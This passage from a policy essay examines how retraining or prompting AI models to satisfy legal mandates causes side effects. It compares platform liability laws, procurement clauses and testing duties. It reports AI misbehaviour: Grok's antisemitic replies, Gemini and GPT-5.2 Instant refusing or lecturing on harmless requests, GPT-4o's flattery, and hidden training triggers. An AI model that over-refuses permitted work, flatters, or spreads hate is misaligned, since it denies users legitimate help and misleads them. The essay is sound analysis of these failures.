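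xAI did not blame the weekend's edit. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts, the company said that a code update late on July 7 had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. By removing lines one at a time and testing the results, xAI identified three culprits. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hatred, a model that followed all three would join in.

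On this account, Grok was over-corrected through its prompt. The company said the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. But on the day of the apology or soon after, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports.

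Both statements could be partly right, since a prompt can only draw out what the weights make possible. The fix doesn't show how much each explanation contributed, because xAI deleted the old instructions and also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, an upgrade it had already planned. A fair test would give the three lines and the same threads to Grok 3 and to other companies' models. If only Grok praised Hitler, its training would be partly responsible. Even then, the more likely cause would be the text it had learned from, which included X posts, rather than training toward a corrective target.

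Users can easily mistake the effects of a prompt for spillover from political training, as an earlier Grok incident shows. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI traced this to an unauthorized edit to the prompt.

### A word limit that made code worse

In April 2026, a prompt had a side effect on a model's ability rather than its tone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic said in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that weeks of internal testing had shown no harm.

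Users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Two unrelated engineering changes were part of the cause, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that a word limit in the prompt had cut performance by 3% on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic deleted the limit four days after adding it.

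The Claude Code case involved no training, so it is not a side effect of training. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the Claude Code prompt, which is stricter than anything OpenAI described for its retrained GPT-4o.

### Two cases the public record does not settle

In February 2024, Google launched a feature for drawing people in its Gemini app and switched it off about three weeks later. The feature had produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that an Indian minister had raised possible violations of his country's IT laws.

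In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the model to show people of more than one ethnicity for requests such as "football players," but had failed to exempt requests that clearly didn't call for such a range. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

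Raghavan, a senior vice president, did not say what the tuning was. It could have been training or prompt rewriting, in which software expands a short request before the image model draws it. Adding words like "of various ethnicities" would suit a request for football players, but adding them to every request would produce the inaccurate images of soldiers. Raghavan described the app as separate from Google's underlying models, which hints at a fault in the product layer. His remark that the model grew more cautious "over time" fits a series of adjustments better than one fixed instruction, but those adjustments could have been made in any layer.

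Whether training caused this episode has some legal importance, because Executive Order 14319 evidently cites the episode and attributes it to training. Google's account does not go that far. In experiments by Graham and colleagues, training GPT-4.1 on diversity-minded workplace advice did shift its politics, so training could explain the episode, but the experiments don't show that it does.

The other unsettled case is GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI replaced in March 2026 after users found it "overly cautious or preachy". *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) shows the old model's reply to a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The old model began with what it could not do, offered calculations with fictional numbers, and asked whether the shot was for a game or for real archery. The new model asked for the arrow's weight and speed.

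This looks like the over-refusal that training on forbidden requests produces, but OpenAI disclosed no cause. The old model's other habits fit poorly with an overreaction to GPT-4o's flattery. When asked why a user couldn't find love in San Francisco, the old model began by assuring them that they were not broken.

### What carries over to a legal mandate

The repairs took anywhere from hours to months:

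| Episode | What the company changed | Repair | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | System prompt, by xAI's account | Suspended replies, then removed the instructions | 16 hours to suspension |
| GPT-4o | Weights | Patched the prompt, then restored the old model | Two days to the patch, about four to the full rollback |
| Claude Code | System prompt | Deleted the line | Four days |
| Gemini | Undisclosed "tuning" | Switched off images of people | About three weeks |
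| Goblins | Weights | Removed the reward and cleaned the data | About four months, with GPT-5.5 still on a prompt patch |

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o quickly, even though the fault was in its weights, because it could restore an earlier model. The goblin problem took longer to fix because there was no unaffected version to return to without losing the new model's other abilities.

A legal duty could prevent a developer from quickly restoring an earlier model. If OpenAI had made the April update to satisfy a statute, the previous model would have been unlawful, and restoring it would have ended the flattery but broken the law. OpenAI could have tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, withdrawn the product, or left the flattery in place while it trained a replacement. Withdrawal, which Google chose, is lawful under almost any mandate, but it is easier for a company that can do without an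 image feature than for an agency that has built its work around a model. A developer that complied through the prompt alone would keep more freedom, since it could reword the instruction within hours and still obey the law.

The conditions that preceded these failures would also arise under a legal mandate. Each company focused on one visible target, such as the variety of people in generated images or the number of thumbs-up ratings, and had no adequate test for what went wrong. A law also sets a visible target, and the public anger that often precedes one gives developers a reason to overshoot the target.

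Haste is a weaker parallel between these failures and training to satisfy legal mandates. Musk's changes to Grok went out over a holiday weekend, while federal vendors had five months between the neutrality order and the memorandum that told agencies how to apply it. Anthropic tested its word limit for weeks without finding the problem, so it needed a broader test rather than more time.

These episodes can't show how often corrections go wrong. Companies rarely publish accounts of adjustments that worked, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its apology. The failures that become public are also the ones users can see. Millions of people could notice flattery, and references to goblins in coding sessions were easy to spot. If a model had become slightly worse at securing databases for one group of clients, few people would have complained,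 and the company might never have looked for the cause.

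## What platform liability laws did to lawful speech

Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic made their corrections by choice. But intermediaries, which are businesses such as message boards and search engines that carry other people's speech, have faced legal penalties for that speech since the 1990s. Researchers have had time to study how they react. The mistake that worries lawyers most is collateral censorship, in which an intermediary removes lawful speech because it fears liability for other people's unlawful speech.

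### Why an intermediary removes too much

Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, builds on earlier work by the law professors Michael Meyerson and Jack Balkin. Any liability for speech makes some people hold back, but Wu argues that holding intermediaries liable does a special harm because they suppress speech that its author, facing the same law, would have published. The author gains something from speaking, such as a reputation, revenge on a dishonest shop, or the satisfaction of warning others. The intermediary gets only advertising money, which hardly depends on any single post. The author also knows whether the story is true, while the intermediary has to judge many posts quickly. Meyerson reasoned that a distributor, which has little invested in the message, will therefore back down at a much milder threat than the author would.

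The leading American decision is the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). In April 1995, an anonymous user of AOL, then a popular online service, advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. Within days Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that AOL became responsible once he had told the company about the posts.

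Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, bars suits that treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write, and an appeals court held that this protection still applies after someone complains about a message. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a service could be liable for leaving the message up but not for taking it down, so it would have a "natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", defamatory or not. Anyone who disliked a message could then pressure the service to remove it by complaining. The judges also thought such liability would discourage services from screening posts, because screening would give them more knowledge to be sued over.

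### The calculation

Let q be the chance that a post will bring a legal penalty, L the cost of that penalty, and v what the host earns by keeping the post. A host that cares only about money removes the post when

q × L > v.

Suppose a customer posts an accusation of fraud against a builder, and the post has a 1% chance of costing whoever is responsible for it $1,000. The expected cost is $10. The host earns ten cents from the post, so it takes the post down. The customer faces the same risk but values warning the neighbors at $50, and so would publish it. The host would remove any post with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a penalty, although nearly all such posts would have led to no penalty.

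Investigating doesn't help the host, because paying a lawyer $20 to settle the question would only give it a 99% chance of keeping ten cents.

The incentive weakens if the law punishes only a pattern of failures, because a single mistake then costs almost nothing. It also weakens if removal has a cost of its own, w, such as lost customers. The host then removes the post only when

q × L > v + w.

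In the example, w would have to reach $9.90 for the host to keep the post. Some supporters of liability rely on this kind of market discipline. Wu replies that the market probably can't solve the whole problem, because users often lack real alternatives and don't know what a host has removed.

### Copyright notices in the United States

Copyright falls outside Section 230. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a service keeps its protection from copyright suits by promptly removing material after a rightsholder sends a notice, which creates much the same incentive that the *Zeran* judges feared. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them to Google's web search, and had legal researchers check each sampled request by hand.

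Nearly 30% of the copyright takedown requests were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the material didn't match the work the sender claimed to own, which implies 4.5 million such errors in the full set. One in 14 raised a question of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Among requests to Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions, but one person had sent 53% of all the image search requests, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without them, the share falls to about 36%.

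These figures count requests, not removals, and a questionable request may still be valid. Google partly funded the work but had no say in the results. Most of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed still had people review notices. The largest had automated the process and rarely had anyone look closely at the automated claims they received. Under the law, people can contest the removal of material they posted by sending a counter-notice, but services described this procedure as impractical and little used. Some services went further than the law requires and filtered uploads before anyone complained.

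### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is the closest of these laws to a modern behavior mandate. From January 2018 it required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days, with fines of up to €50 million. Critics predicted that networks would delete almost anything reported, because German law has no penalty for removing a lawful post.

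The networks' reports for the first six months of NetzDG, Germany's platform liability law, don't support the claim that it led to over-blocking, the removal of lawful posts. Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany's NetzDG*, found that removal rates for reported posts ranged from 10.8% at Twitter to 21.2% at Facebook. The German federal government's own evaluation (Bundesregierung, 2020) put the average at about 20% and found no sign of over-blocking. The government also acknowledged that the data couldn't show whether individual decisions were right, so a network with a low removal rate could still have removed lawful posts and left unlawful ones up.

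The law's design probably explains much of this restraint. The government's guidelines allow fines for failing to remove posts only where a network's system has failed, so a single wrong decision brings no fine. In the calculation, L is therefore close to zero for any one post. Some illegal material stayed up despite the law, possibly for this reason. When the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremism online, reported illegal videos to YouTube in early 2020, YouTube blocked 35% of them. The group had also supported Echikson and Knodt's study.

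Lawful posts could still have been removed under platforms' own rules. Echikson and Knodt found that Facebook made NetzDG complaints hard to file and preferred to remove posts under its own, vaguer community standards, which reduced its exposure to the law. The German government doesn't automatically count the removal of a lawful post under a network's own rules as over-blocking, though the person who posted it might not see the difference.

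The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) reached a much gloomier conclusion. The think tank collected 1,276,731 comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three countries over two weeks in the summer of 2023 and recorded which ones disappeared. Lawyers then judged whether the 43,497 deleted comments were legal.

| Country | Facebook comments deleted | Share of those that were lawful | YouTube comments deleted | Share of those that were lawful |
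|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that the German figures could reflect fear of NetzDG fines. That is possible for YouTube, where Germany had the highest deletion rate, but the law applied to Facebook too, where the German rate was about half the French one. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and some deleted comments were spam.

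Evidence from Denmark, where NetzDG didn't apply, is more damaging to the theory. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook, using similar methods, found that 98.9% of deleted comments were lawful, the same figure as for German YouTube. Most comments are lawful, so most deleted comments will be too, whatever the law. The share of lawful comments deleted before and after NetzDG took effect would be a better measure, but neither study provides it.

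*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared the periods before and after NetzDG. The study used Google software to score the toxicity of every available tweet containing the word "refugee". Among the users who had been most toxic before the law, the score fell by 19% relative to its earlier average. The study found no sign that people withdrew from controversial subjects or complained more about censorship. The platforms that NetzDG covered also gained 8.1% more users, compared with other platforms and other countries.

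This is the best evidence that a law with large fines can change the behavior it targets without an obvious drop in political discussion. But the researchers could see only tweets that had not been removed, and they say that any harm to free speech is harder to measure. Two of them, Müller and Schwarz, later warned in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that removing posts may distort online speech. They suggested having language models soften hateful wording instead.

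The European Union's Digital Services Act protects users whose posts are removed by requiring platforms to explain the removal and hear complaints about it. The act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. The comments in The Future of Free Speech's study date from just before the act applied, so they can't show whether these duties reduce wrongful removals.

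### FOSTA and the services that closed

In the United States, the Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018 removed part of Section 230's protection and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the law's first three years in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). Prosecutors had brought one case under the new criminal provision, in June 2020, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230, New GAO Report Points Out* (2021). One person had sued for damages under the same provision, and GAO reports that a court dismissed the suit in March 2021.

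According to The New Republic, websites stepped up their removal of sex workers as the FOSTA-SESTA bills passed the House and then the Senate. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads section, most of which had nothing to do with trafficking. Other services rewrote their terms to exclude anyone in the sex trade, including people whose work was legal. A later Brookings analysis of Section 230 cites studies suggesting that sex workers who lost these sites faced more danger, because some had to work on the street.

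It is hard to say how much of this FOSTA caused, because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling sex, the same month the act became law. GAO concluded that nobody could trace the changes in the market to one event or the other. But the seizure can't explain the Craigslist closure or the removals during the votes, which came before it.

These companies couldn't have known that prosecutors would use the law only once. They had to estimate their legal risk before any court had interpreted the wording, and the possible penalties included prison. A vague rule can therefore suppress more lawful activity in its first months, before anyone has broken or enforced it, than it does later.

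### Whether the analogy holds for AI

An AI developer may not legally be an intermediary. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. The user wants the answer, but the company collects about the same subscription fee whether or not the model answers one doubtful question. The developer could therefore be liable as an author while having only a host's incentive to allow the speech, the combination that Wu's theory predicts will suppress the most speech.

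Customers may push harder against a chatbot's refusals than against a platform's deletions. Suppose each refusal has a one in 1,000 chance of losing the developer a subscriber worth $200, an expected cost of 20 cents. If an answer about medicine has a one in ten million chance of leading to a $1 million judgment, its expected cost is 10 cents, and the developer lets the model answer. If the developer's lawyers put the chance at one in a million, the expected cost is $1, and the developer has the model refuse. Nobody can estimate such small chances to within a factor of ten, so whether the model answers depends largely on how cautious the lawyers are.

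Developers respond to market pressure. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant after users complained that it was preachy. But this pressure works best for requests that many paying customers make. Craigslist's other customers didn't leave when it closed its personal ads, and the growth in users under NetzDG suggests that some customers prefer a stricter service.

A platform doesn't have the facts that determine whether a post is defamatory, but an AI developer can write thousands of requests it knows to be harmless, run them before release and count the refusals. This costs little, and a legislator could ask to see the results, but the tests cover only the requests that somebody thought to include.

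When a platform wrongly deletes a post, its author can notice, object and get it back, and outsiders can count what is missing, as The Future of Free Speech did. When a developer retrains a model, the change affects every conversation at once and leaves no deleted item to restore. Users can see an outright refusal, but a user whose answer merely omits something has no reason to complain. Few people used the copyright counter-notice even though they could see what had been removed. To count the losses from retraining, somebody would have to ask the old and new versions the same questions, and with a closed model only the developer may still have the old one.

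Some chatbot companies have restricted lawful uses of their products, mostly by minors, after being sued. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, ended open-ended chats for people under 18 in November 2025, about a year after a mother sued the company over her teenage son's suicide. In August 2025, the parents of another teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Three weeks later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing, and would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age.

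Both companies were also facing regulators and bad publicity, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Many parents would welcome the restrictions, and Altman said that ChatGPT should still help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. But a rule that treats users as minors when their age is in doubt resembles the host's calculation, and an adult novelist the software mistakes for a teenager would lose help with a lawful book.

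## What current rules ask developers to test after retraining

Platform liability laws rarely required anyone to count the lawful posts that were removed, but a rule on AI behavior could require developers to measure the side effects of retraining. Among the main American, European and Chinese texts, only a Chinese standard sets a limit on a side effect. One US contract clause requires vendors to report side effects, but only those they find.

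### The OMB memorandum and the agencies that follow it

OMB's M-26-04 relies mostly on documents. An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a feedback channel, and the developer's "card" summarizing the model's training, risks and test scores. For more sensitive uses, the agency may also ask for bias test results and scores on helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. M-26-04 doesn't require the agency to ask for scores from before and after a change, so a vendor could report a good accuracy score without revealing that the previous version scored higher.

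The feedback channel is for outputs that violate the two neutrality principles, so an agency programmer who noticed that the model had started writing insecure code would have no reason to report that there.

The penalties apply only to the target behavior, so a vendor risks its contract if it trains too little for neutrality, but not if it trains too much and damages something else. Agencies must make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The White House (2025) also directed that a vendor that loses a contract this way, after a reasonable period to fix the problem, must pay the cost of removing the model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and that would be a natural time to ask what else the retraining had changed.

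The Energy Department went further in Acquisition Letter 2026-05, in force since May 8, 2026. AI systems must pass tests for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before use. A contract clause attached to the letter requires contractors to re-verify compliance every year and to give advance written notice of changes likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. A contractor that has fine-tuned someone else's model must explain, if asked, how the fine-tuning is "reasonably expected to affect behavior, bias, or risk profile".

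That last duty comes close to covering spillover, but a contractor can satisfy it with a prediction, and the best predictions of spillover so far have come from training models and testing them. The clause can also cause spillover, because if the department finds repeated inaccuracies, the contractor must correct them at its own expense, possibly through "additional training or tuning". The contractor doesn't have to rerun the other tests afterward. For now, the letter also exempts the management contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories.

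The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that the department's buyers can adapt: a form for choosing which documents to request, and wording for solicitations and contracts. Complying with the neutrality principles is mandatory, but each buying office decides how much evidence to request based on the risk. One office could therefore require test results for a retrained model that another office buys without them.

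### The dispute over the General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the contracts through which many agencies buy commercial products, spent most of 2026 arguing with vendors over a contract clause it had drafted. The March draft barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, but said this did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights". The civil liberties groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC called the two provisions contradictory in their *Request for Comment* (2026), because many refusals come from a model's training. GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

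The June draft kept the neutrality principles. The software trade association BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called their implementation infeasible in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026). It asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to use widely available tests in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". According to the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA (商傳媒, 2026), BSA also argued that perfect accuracy is unattainable because a language model gives probable answers and can't be as exact as a calculator.

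BSA is right that nobody can guarantee every answer, but a contract can set an error rate, and the Energy Department already tells its buyers to set minimum accuracy thresholds. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer because the results of neutrality tests depend so much on which test is used. Civil liberties groups, which seldom side with large vendors, agreed with this complaint. EPIC and its partners objected that the June draft gave developers no way to measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy".

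GSA largely gave way. The final text requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, a change that a procurement scholar greeted with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that EFF's legal director said she could not interpret. It may also suspend a model at any time.

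The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its standard contract rules agency-wide without waiting for formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to the government's main standing contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Its terms on model changes received less attention than its political terms but matter more for spillover. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's outputs more biased, weakens its safeguards, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. "Performance" is broad enough to include how secure the model's code is. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how contractors evaluated it and any harm they found (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*).

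But the seven-day reporting period starts when the contractor identifies the problem, and the clause sets no minimum for testing. A contractor that tests its retrained model widely will find more to report than one that tests only for neutrality, so a contractor worried about losing the contract has a reason not to test widely.

Agencies can, however, run their own tests. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency may also run automated tests on the system as its staff use it. An agency that prepared its test questions before the side-by-side period began could use these terms to measure spillover directly. A contractor that resells another company's model has a weaker duty, because it may get little warning itself.

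### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Providers must keep documentation of training and evaluation up to date. Providers of the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with making weapons. A leftward shift in a model's answers about crime, or weaker code for one group of clients, probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk.

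A company that retrains somebody else's model usually doesn't have these duties. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, it becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to side effects. A small Qwen model learned to refuse harmless questions from about 40,400 refusals repeated 12 times, which is 242 million tokens at 500 tokens each. If the original model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 3.3 trillion, nearly 14,000 times as many. The political shift in GPT-4.1 took only 200 examples.

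High-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, will face a stricter test, because a "substantial modification" to one requires a new conformity assessment covering accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That assessment would catch some side effects on the task the system is meant to do. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems. The same amendments introduced the ban on sexual images, which doesn't require developers to count how many lawful images their systems refuse.

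### China's assessment before launch

Article 17 of the Chinese measures requires a security assessment before the launch of any service offered to the public that could influence opinion. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654, sets the passing scores. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, which covers risks from subversion to discrimination, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. Each sample must have at least 300 questions, and the harmless ones must include sensitive topics, such as China's political system and history.

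The 5% limit is the only pass mark these texts set for a side effect. Providers must also repeat the assessment after important model updates, so they check again when retraining might have changed something.

The check is still narrow. It measures the refusal rate but not how much that rate has changed, so a model whose refusals of harmless questions rose from zero to 4% would pass. It also misses insecure code and the speeches about China that CEIAS found. The state has a reason to limit refusals in particular, since a chatbot that won't discuss China's history can't spread the official version of it.

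These are the main rules side by side:

| Rule | Test of the required behavior | Check on other behavior |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 | Bias results, if the agency asks | None required |
| Energy Department letter | Bias tests, re-verified every year | Accuracy and security tests before first use |
| GSA clause | The government may run its own | Vendor must report any decline it identifies |
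| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | No fixed test for the image ban | Tests for large-scale risks |
| Chinese standard | 90% acceptable answers, 95% refusal of forbidden questions | At most 5% refusal of harmless questions |

### Change control for medical software

Medical device regulators have already had to decide how to handle software that manufacturers keep retraining. A 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which covers future modifications. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release those modifications without a new application.

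Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with the pass marks fixed in advance. It then assesses the benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device, including how one change might affect another. Suppose a company wants to retrain software that looks for strokes on brain scans so that it works with a new brand of scanner. The company would have to show that the new version works on the new scanner and still works on the old ones. If the new version failed, the company would record the failure and not release that version.

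The EU AI Act has a similar provision, under which changes that a provider planned at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The FDA's plan transfers only partly to language models. Stroke software has one job, so its maker knows what to test, but people use chatbots for so many things that a developer can't easily know what to test. The maker of stroke software also wants the update and can abandon it if it fails. A developer retraining under a mandate can't keep the old version if the law now forbids it, so a testing duty for mandates also needs a way to relax the rule.

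### What a workable duty would contain

The first element is a fixed set of tests that the developer runs on the old and new versions to check behavior the mandate does not target. The experiments and audits suggest that the set should cover code written for different clients, harmless questions that sound dangerous, skeptical users' questions about settled science, flattery, and political questions far from the subject of the mandate. The developer should run each test in several languages and formats.

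Comparing only the old and new versions would blame the mandate for drift and for every other change in the update. A third version would separate them, trained in the same way but without the examples written to satisfy the law. For a given test, with each term standing for the score of one version,

effect of the mandate = (trained with the mandated examples) − (trained without them).

The developer would need the first comparison to decide whether the new version is fit to release, and the regulator would need the second to decide whether the law is at fault.

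The tests also need a threshold for how much change counts as a failure. If any detectable change counted, a model that had not changed would fail at least one of 40 independent tests 87% of the time, given the usual 5% chance of a false alarm on each. A better threshold is a minimum size, such as three percentage points, with a second run on fresh questions for any test where the change exceeds it.

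The tests also have to be large enough to detect a change of that size. If 19% of a model's programs had severe flaws before training, as CrowdStrike found for DeepSeek-R1, a developer would need about 2,800 programs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. With the 250 programs that CrowdStrike had for each prompt, the rise would have to be about 11 points to be detected as reliably.

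Developers would disclose the scores for every version, including the failures, and the fixed wording that surrounded the training examples, so that regulators could look for hidden triggers with tests in the same format. This would not require model weights, which are among the sensitive technical data that OMB already advises agencies to avoid demanding.

Finally, the developer would need a way to have the mandate suspended, which none of the American texts provides. GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model, but a vendor can't ask it to suspend the requirement. US fuel law shows what such a process might look like. Refiners must blend set amounts of renewable fuel, but the Environmental Protection Agency may waive the amounts if they would severely harm the economy or the environment. The agency refused a request from Texas in 2008 and requests from several states in 2012, so allowing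 waivers doesn't have to make a rule ineffective.

For an AI mandate, relief could mean temporarily letting the developer restore the previous version, or use a filter to comply while it tries a narrower kind of training. A company that disliked a rule might train carelessly and then cite the damage to get relief. To prevent this, the regulator could ask for evidence that the developer had tried the known remedies, such as adding harmless requests that resemble the ones the model is trained to refuse. For the ban on sexual images, the regulator should be able to suspend only the required method, not the ban itself, because the harm to victims would outweigh the loss of some virtual clothing try-ons.

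### Objections to a testing duty

A fixed set of tests finds only the changes that somebody thought to look for, apart from side effects that recur across training targets, such as flattery. A developer can also compare the old and new versions of a model on a random sample of ordinary conversations and rank words and subjects by how much their frequency changed. "Goblin" would probably have appeared near the top of such a list even if nobody at OpenAI had anticipated it. The comparison would still miss hidden triggers unless the sample happened to include them.

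Developers could also train on the tests. Publishing evaluation methods, as BSA wants, would make this easier, but a vendor cannot challenge a bad result from an undisclosed test. The regulator could publish its method and last year's questions and keep the current ones secret, as examination boards do. Training to pass is also less harmful for some tests than for others. A vendor that trains widely on secure code to pass a code security test makes its model's code more secure, while training to pass a test of political opinions may only make the model's answers vaguer.

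Cost is a concern for small firms. The trade group ACT (2026) told GSA that its draft placed a disproportionate burden on them, and asked for a risk-based standard in place of "material change". Running the tests would be cheap. Forty tests with 2,800 answers from each of three versions come to 336,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, that is about $3,400, and paying a second model to grade the answers might double it. Training the third version of a very large model would cost far more, as would the staff and lawyers. The duty should therefore fall on the company that changes the weights. BSA complained that GSA's clause imposes requirements on integrators, which build products on other companies' models and can't force those companies to act.

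The objection about state power is the hardest to answer, because whoever chooses the tests decides which changes count as damage. An administration that wanted to move models to the right could include tests that flag every move to the left and leave out tests that flag moves to the right. Comparing the retrained model with the old one, instead of setting a correct answer, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the old model becomes the standard and it had leanings too.

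A partial answer is to set pass marks only where people of different politics want the same thing, such as secure code, correct dosages and answers to harmless questions. For opinions, the developer would publish how far the model's answers had shifted, with no pass mark. This gives up some protection, because a vendor could deliver a model whose politics had moved a long way, but its customers would know. One or more independent standards bodies could choose the questions.

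### Rules on the product instead of the weights

Legislators could avoid much of the problem by regulating what reaches the user rather than the model's weights. GSA tried to do this with the sentence about retraining in its March draft. That sentence fit poorly with a ban on refusals, because many refusals could be removed only by retraining. It would suit a rule on neutrality or forbidden images, which developers can often satisfy without changing the weights.

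Labeling rules interfere least with a model's other behavior. China has required services to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU AI Act includes a similar requirement. A service can attach a visible notice after the model has finished writing, so the notice can't change how the model writes code. But a label doesn't address content that is harmful even when everyone knows a machine made it, such as a fake nude of a real person.

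Filters can block such content, and their mistakes are easier to study than a model's because the developer can log each blocked answer. The developer can also adjust the filter without retraining the model. But filters also block harmless requests, as Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5 showed, and prompt instructions can do damage too, as Anthropic's word limit did.

A vendor could retrain a separate copy of its model for federal agencies and leave its main model alone, so that one government's demands don't affect other users. Any side effects would then affect only the agencies, and fewer users would be able to notice them. The vendor would also have to test and update two models, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

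None of these rules works well for open weights, or for a ruling like the one in Munich, where the court objected to what the weights contain. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting developers comply in any way that leaves the weights unchanged, and requiring tests for side effects only from those that retrain. Companies with closed models would then have a reason to try a filter first, while open-weight developers, who often have no choice but to retrain, would do most of the testing.
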